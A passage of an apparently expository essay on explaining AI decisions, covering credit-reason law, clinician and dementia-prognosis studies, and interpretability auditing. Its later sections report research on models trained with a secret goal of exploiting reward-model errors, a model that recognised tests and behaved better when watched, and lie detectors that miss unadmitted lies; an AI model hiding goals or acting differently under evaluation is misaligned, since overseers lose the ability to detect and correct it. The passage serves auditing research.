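An American lender that uses a complex model still has a duty to give accurate reasons, though no current circular spells this out. In 2022, the CFPB stated in Circular 2022-03 that the duty applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms, but the agency's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists that circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The agency withdrew 67 documents that day, and according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, the withdrawals are not necessarily final. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the circular's withdrawal did not affect the statute or the official interpretation of Regulation B.

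The CFPB also changed Regulation B. The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. It removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than another, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency will no longer use statistical analyses of this kind under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic remains, as do the rules on notices.

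This affects which question an explanation has to answer. Of the two regulators in the earlier hiring example, only the one who objects to different ratings for applicants identical except for sex could still rely on Regulation B. To pursue that objection, an investigator needs to know whether the model responds to a protected characteristic or to something the lender uses in its place.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as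 the starting date for this right, but the EU has since revised its timetable for high-risk systems.

An account of the model alone leaves out part of what Article 86 requires. If a loan officer saw the model's score and could overrule it, the applicant needs to know that too. The Article does not specify how to choose the "main elements", so European lenders also have to choose a reference and decide how to treat joint effects.

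### Doctors deciding with explanations

In medicine, researchers can test an explanation by checking whether it improves diagnoses. Jabbour and colleagues did this in a randomised study published in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

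| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Predictions from a standard model | +2.9 |
| The same, with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Predictions from a deliberately biased model | −11.3 |
| The same, with heat maps | −9.1 |

The biased models used shortcuts, such as diagnosing pneumonia because a patient was 80 or over. The heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had no bearing on the diagnosis, which should have alerted the clinicians to the problem. With the heat maps, clinicians recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

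The form of the explanation may be part of the problem. A heat map can show that a model responded to a region of an X-ray, but not that it was using the region to estimate the patient's age. The sentence "the model diagnoses pneumonia in everyone over 80" would have given the clinicians a concept they could act on, but this is a guess, because the study did not test such sentences. The study does show that clinicians cannot rely on heat maps to protect patients from a bad model, even when the maps point to the wrong evidence.

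### Explaining a prognosis when tests are missing

Doctors often have to decide before all the test results are in. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) studies explanations in this situation. The model predicts whether a person with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. It uses age, education and memory tests, along with four costlier sources: an MRI scan, a PET scan for amyloid protein, a spinal fluid test and a genetic test. Kamalov took 307 people who had all the results, hid every combination of these four, then restored the hidden results to see how the prediction changed.

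A model needs some way to cope with a missing result, such as filling in the average. An attribution method may then give credit to a test that the patient never had, which Kamalov calls phantom attribution:

phantom share = total size of the attributions to missing tests / total size of all attributions.

If an explanation assigns 0.20 to memory tests, 0.04 to age and 0.06 to a PET scan that never took place, the phantom share is 0.06/0.30, or 20 per cent. Kamalov compared five ways of handling missing results and found average phantom shares of 12 to 23 per cent. When all four costly tests were missing, the shares were 28 to 45 per cent.

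One method at first appeared to have no phantom attribution. It filled in the average result, and the attributions also used the average patient as their reference, so the difference was zero by construction. With a sample of real patients as the reference, its phantom share was 18 per cent. As with the lender's reference profile, the explanation depended on the reference chosen, even though the model stayed the same.

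Kamalov holds that a faithful attribution would give a missing test no credit. That is too strict for a claim about the model, which may respond to the value filled in for the missing result. But a doctor who reads "PET scan: lowers the risk" will take it as a fact about the patient, so the attribution can pass a causal test and still mislead the doctor. It should at least be labelled to show that the value came from other people's scans.

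The study then had four language models turn the attributions into short reports for doctors. Three were Qwen2.5 models, whose weights are publicly available, and the fourth was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Together they wrote 51,200 reports under four sets of instructions. The table shows how often a report was right about whether a missing test would change the prediction. Kamalov counted a prediction as changed if restoring the test result moved the predicted probability by at least 10 percentage points.

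| Instructions | Qwen2.5 models | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a report from the attributions | 38.7% | 16.8% |
| The same, with the missing tests named | 26.8% | 6.3% |
| Fill in a fixed template | 40.5% | 81.5% |
| Fill in the template, then revise any claims that fail a check | 69.4% | 99.9% |

Across all four sets of instructions, only 26 per cent of the Qwen models' statements and 17 per cent of Claude's concerned a test that really changed the prediction. Always predicting that the test would make no difference would therefore have been right about 74 per cent of the time for the Qwen models and 83 per cent for Claude. Neither the Qwen models' best result nor Claude's result with the template alone beats this baseline.

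The 99.9 per cent score has a different weakness. To check a claim about a missing test, the program restored the hidden result, ran the prediction again, and told Claude if the claim was wrong. A doctor deciding whether to order a scan does not have the result yet. The score shows that Claude could correct a statement with the help of the answer, but not that it could advise on a real patient.

A yes-or-no statement may also be the wrong kind of answer to the doctor's question. Restoring the PET scan changed the prediction in 26 to 43 per cent of cases, depending on how the model handled missing data. A hospital can know in advance how often the scan has made a difference for similar patients, and a report could include that figure. The doctor would still have to judge whether a 10-point change would affect the patient's treatment.

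Of 50 reports by the Qwen models, 27 contained another kind of error, a claim that contradicted the attribution or misstated a fact about the patient, such as their sex. One treated the missing tests as reassuring negative results. A language model found these errors and a physician confirmed them all, though a physician working without its list might have found others. Kamalov checked the reports against the model they explained and the patients' records, but did not test whether the reports improved doctors' decisions.

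### Searching for a planted objective

Someone auditing a language model may not know what to look for. Researchers can still test auditing methods by training a model to have a secret goal and asking people who don't know the goal to find it.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an experiment in 2025. They trained a model to have the goal of exploiting errors in reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the goal. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed. The experiment shows that people could find the goal with enough access, but not how much interpretability methods helped them, because the successful teams also had the training data.

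Comparing the same auditors with and without a method is more informative. In the earlier test of natural language autoencoders, automated auditors found a model's hidden motive more often when they had the descriptions of its activations. This is good evidence that the method helps auditors find that kind of motive in that kind of model.

An auditor's success with a tool is much weaker evidence that any single description is correct than that the tool is useful. Suppose a tool gives an auditor 20 descriptions of a model's activations, and only one correctly mentions the hidden goal. An auditor who checks each one against the model's behaviour will rule out the false ones and find the goal, and the experiment will count as a success although 19 of the descriptions were wrong. Someone who read one of the 20 at random without checking it would be misled 95 per cent of the time.

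Finding a model's goal also doesn't show how the model pursues it. An auditor may correctly report that a model seeks high grades after reading a description that attributes the goal to the wrong activations. An engineer who then edited those activations to remove the goal might have no effect on it.

Experimenters can learn more by including some models with no planted goal. If auditors also report a secret goal in half of these, their successes on the other models are weaker evidence that they can detect planted goals. This applies the reasoning behind computational nulls to people and their tools. But researchers know the planted goal only because they put it there, and a goal that emerges during ordinary training may leave different traces.

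### Is success on a task enough?

Some researchers want to judge interpretability mainly by practical results of this kind. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Their team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely but was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own. The team now chooses a larger aim, such as making sure that models behave the same way whether or not they are being tested, and then a proxy task, which is a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for that aim. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they had made progress towards the aim.

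Their main example is their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with few features, but they could not say how a given error would affect anyone using the features. They learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that classifiers built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. The features did help researchers notice things they had not thought to look for, including a hidden goal. The team reduced its work on the method as a result.

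They also describe how Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and more elaborate vectors from sparse autoencoders worked no better. The researchers did not need a full account of how the model recognised tests.

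Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if no other account of the model's internals would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real aim. They grant that a method that merely works may be good enough for exploration, but for safety-critical uses they want to know why it works and when it will stop working. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that fail when someone rephrases the question, and classifiers that fail on new kinds of data. They think conditions for identifiability would show in advance which assumption to check and what failure to expect if it is false.

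Google DeepMind's researchers recognise much of this danger. They imagine a lie detector that only notices when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss every lie told without one. The score would be consistent with the detector responding either to deception or to admissions. The researchers recommend repeatedly asking how the proxy could differ from the real aim, and testing on different data. Testing the detector on lies without admissions would rule out one of the two explanations, which is what Joshi and colleagues ask for.

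Both sides of the argument also cite the poor results of classifiers built on sparse autoencoders, and each draws a correct conclusion from them. The pragmatists conclude that practical tests expose weaknesses that reconstruction scores hide, and Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training data never determined which features would carry over to new cases.

The main disagreement is about cases that nobody can test yet, such as models more capable than today's. Joshi and colleagues are right that an explanation's past success does not by itself show that it will hold in those cases. But their alternative depends on assumptions about the new cases that researchers may also be unable to check. It is also too demanding if it means ruling out every rival explanation, since the experiments on small networks found thousands that fitted equally well. In a workable version, researchers would focus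 on ruling out rivals that predict a different result where the explanation will be used.

The rise in misaligned behaviour to 8 per cent in the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 has two possible explanations. Subtracting the vector may have made the model less aware of being tested, so that its usual behaviour appeared, or it may simply have made the model behave worse. Google DeepMind's researchers call telling these apart a core difficulty. One check is to subtract the same vector in conversations that the model already takes to be real. If this only removes awareness of tests, the model's behaviour there should hardly change, but if it does general damage, misaligned behaviour should increase there too.
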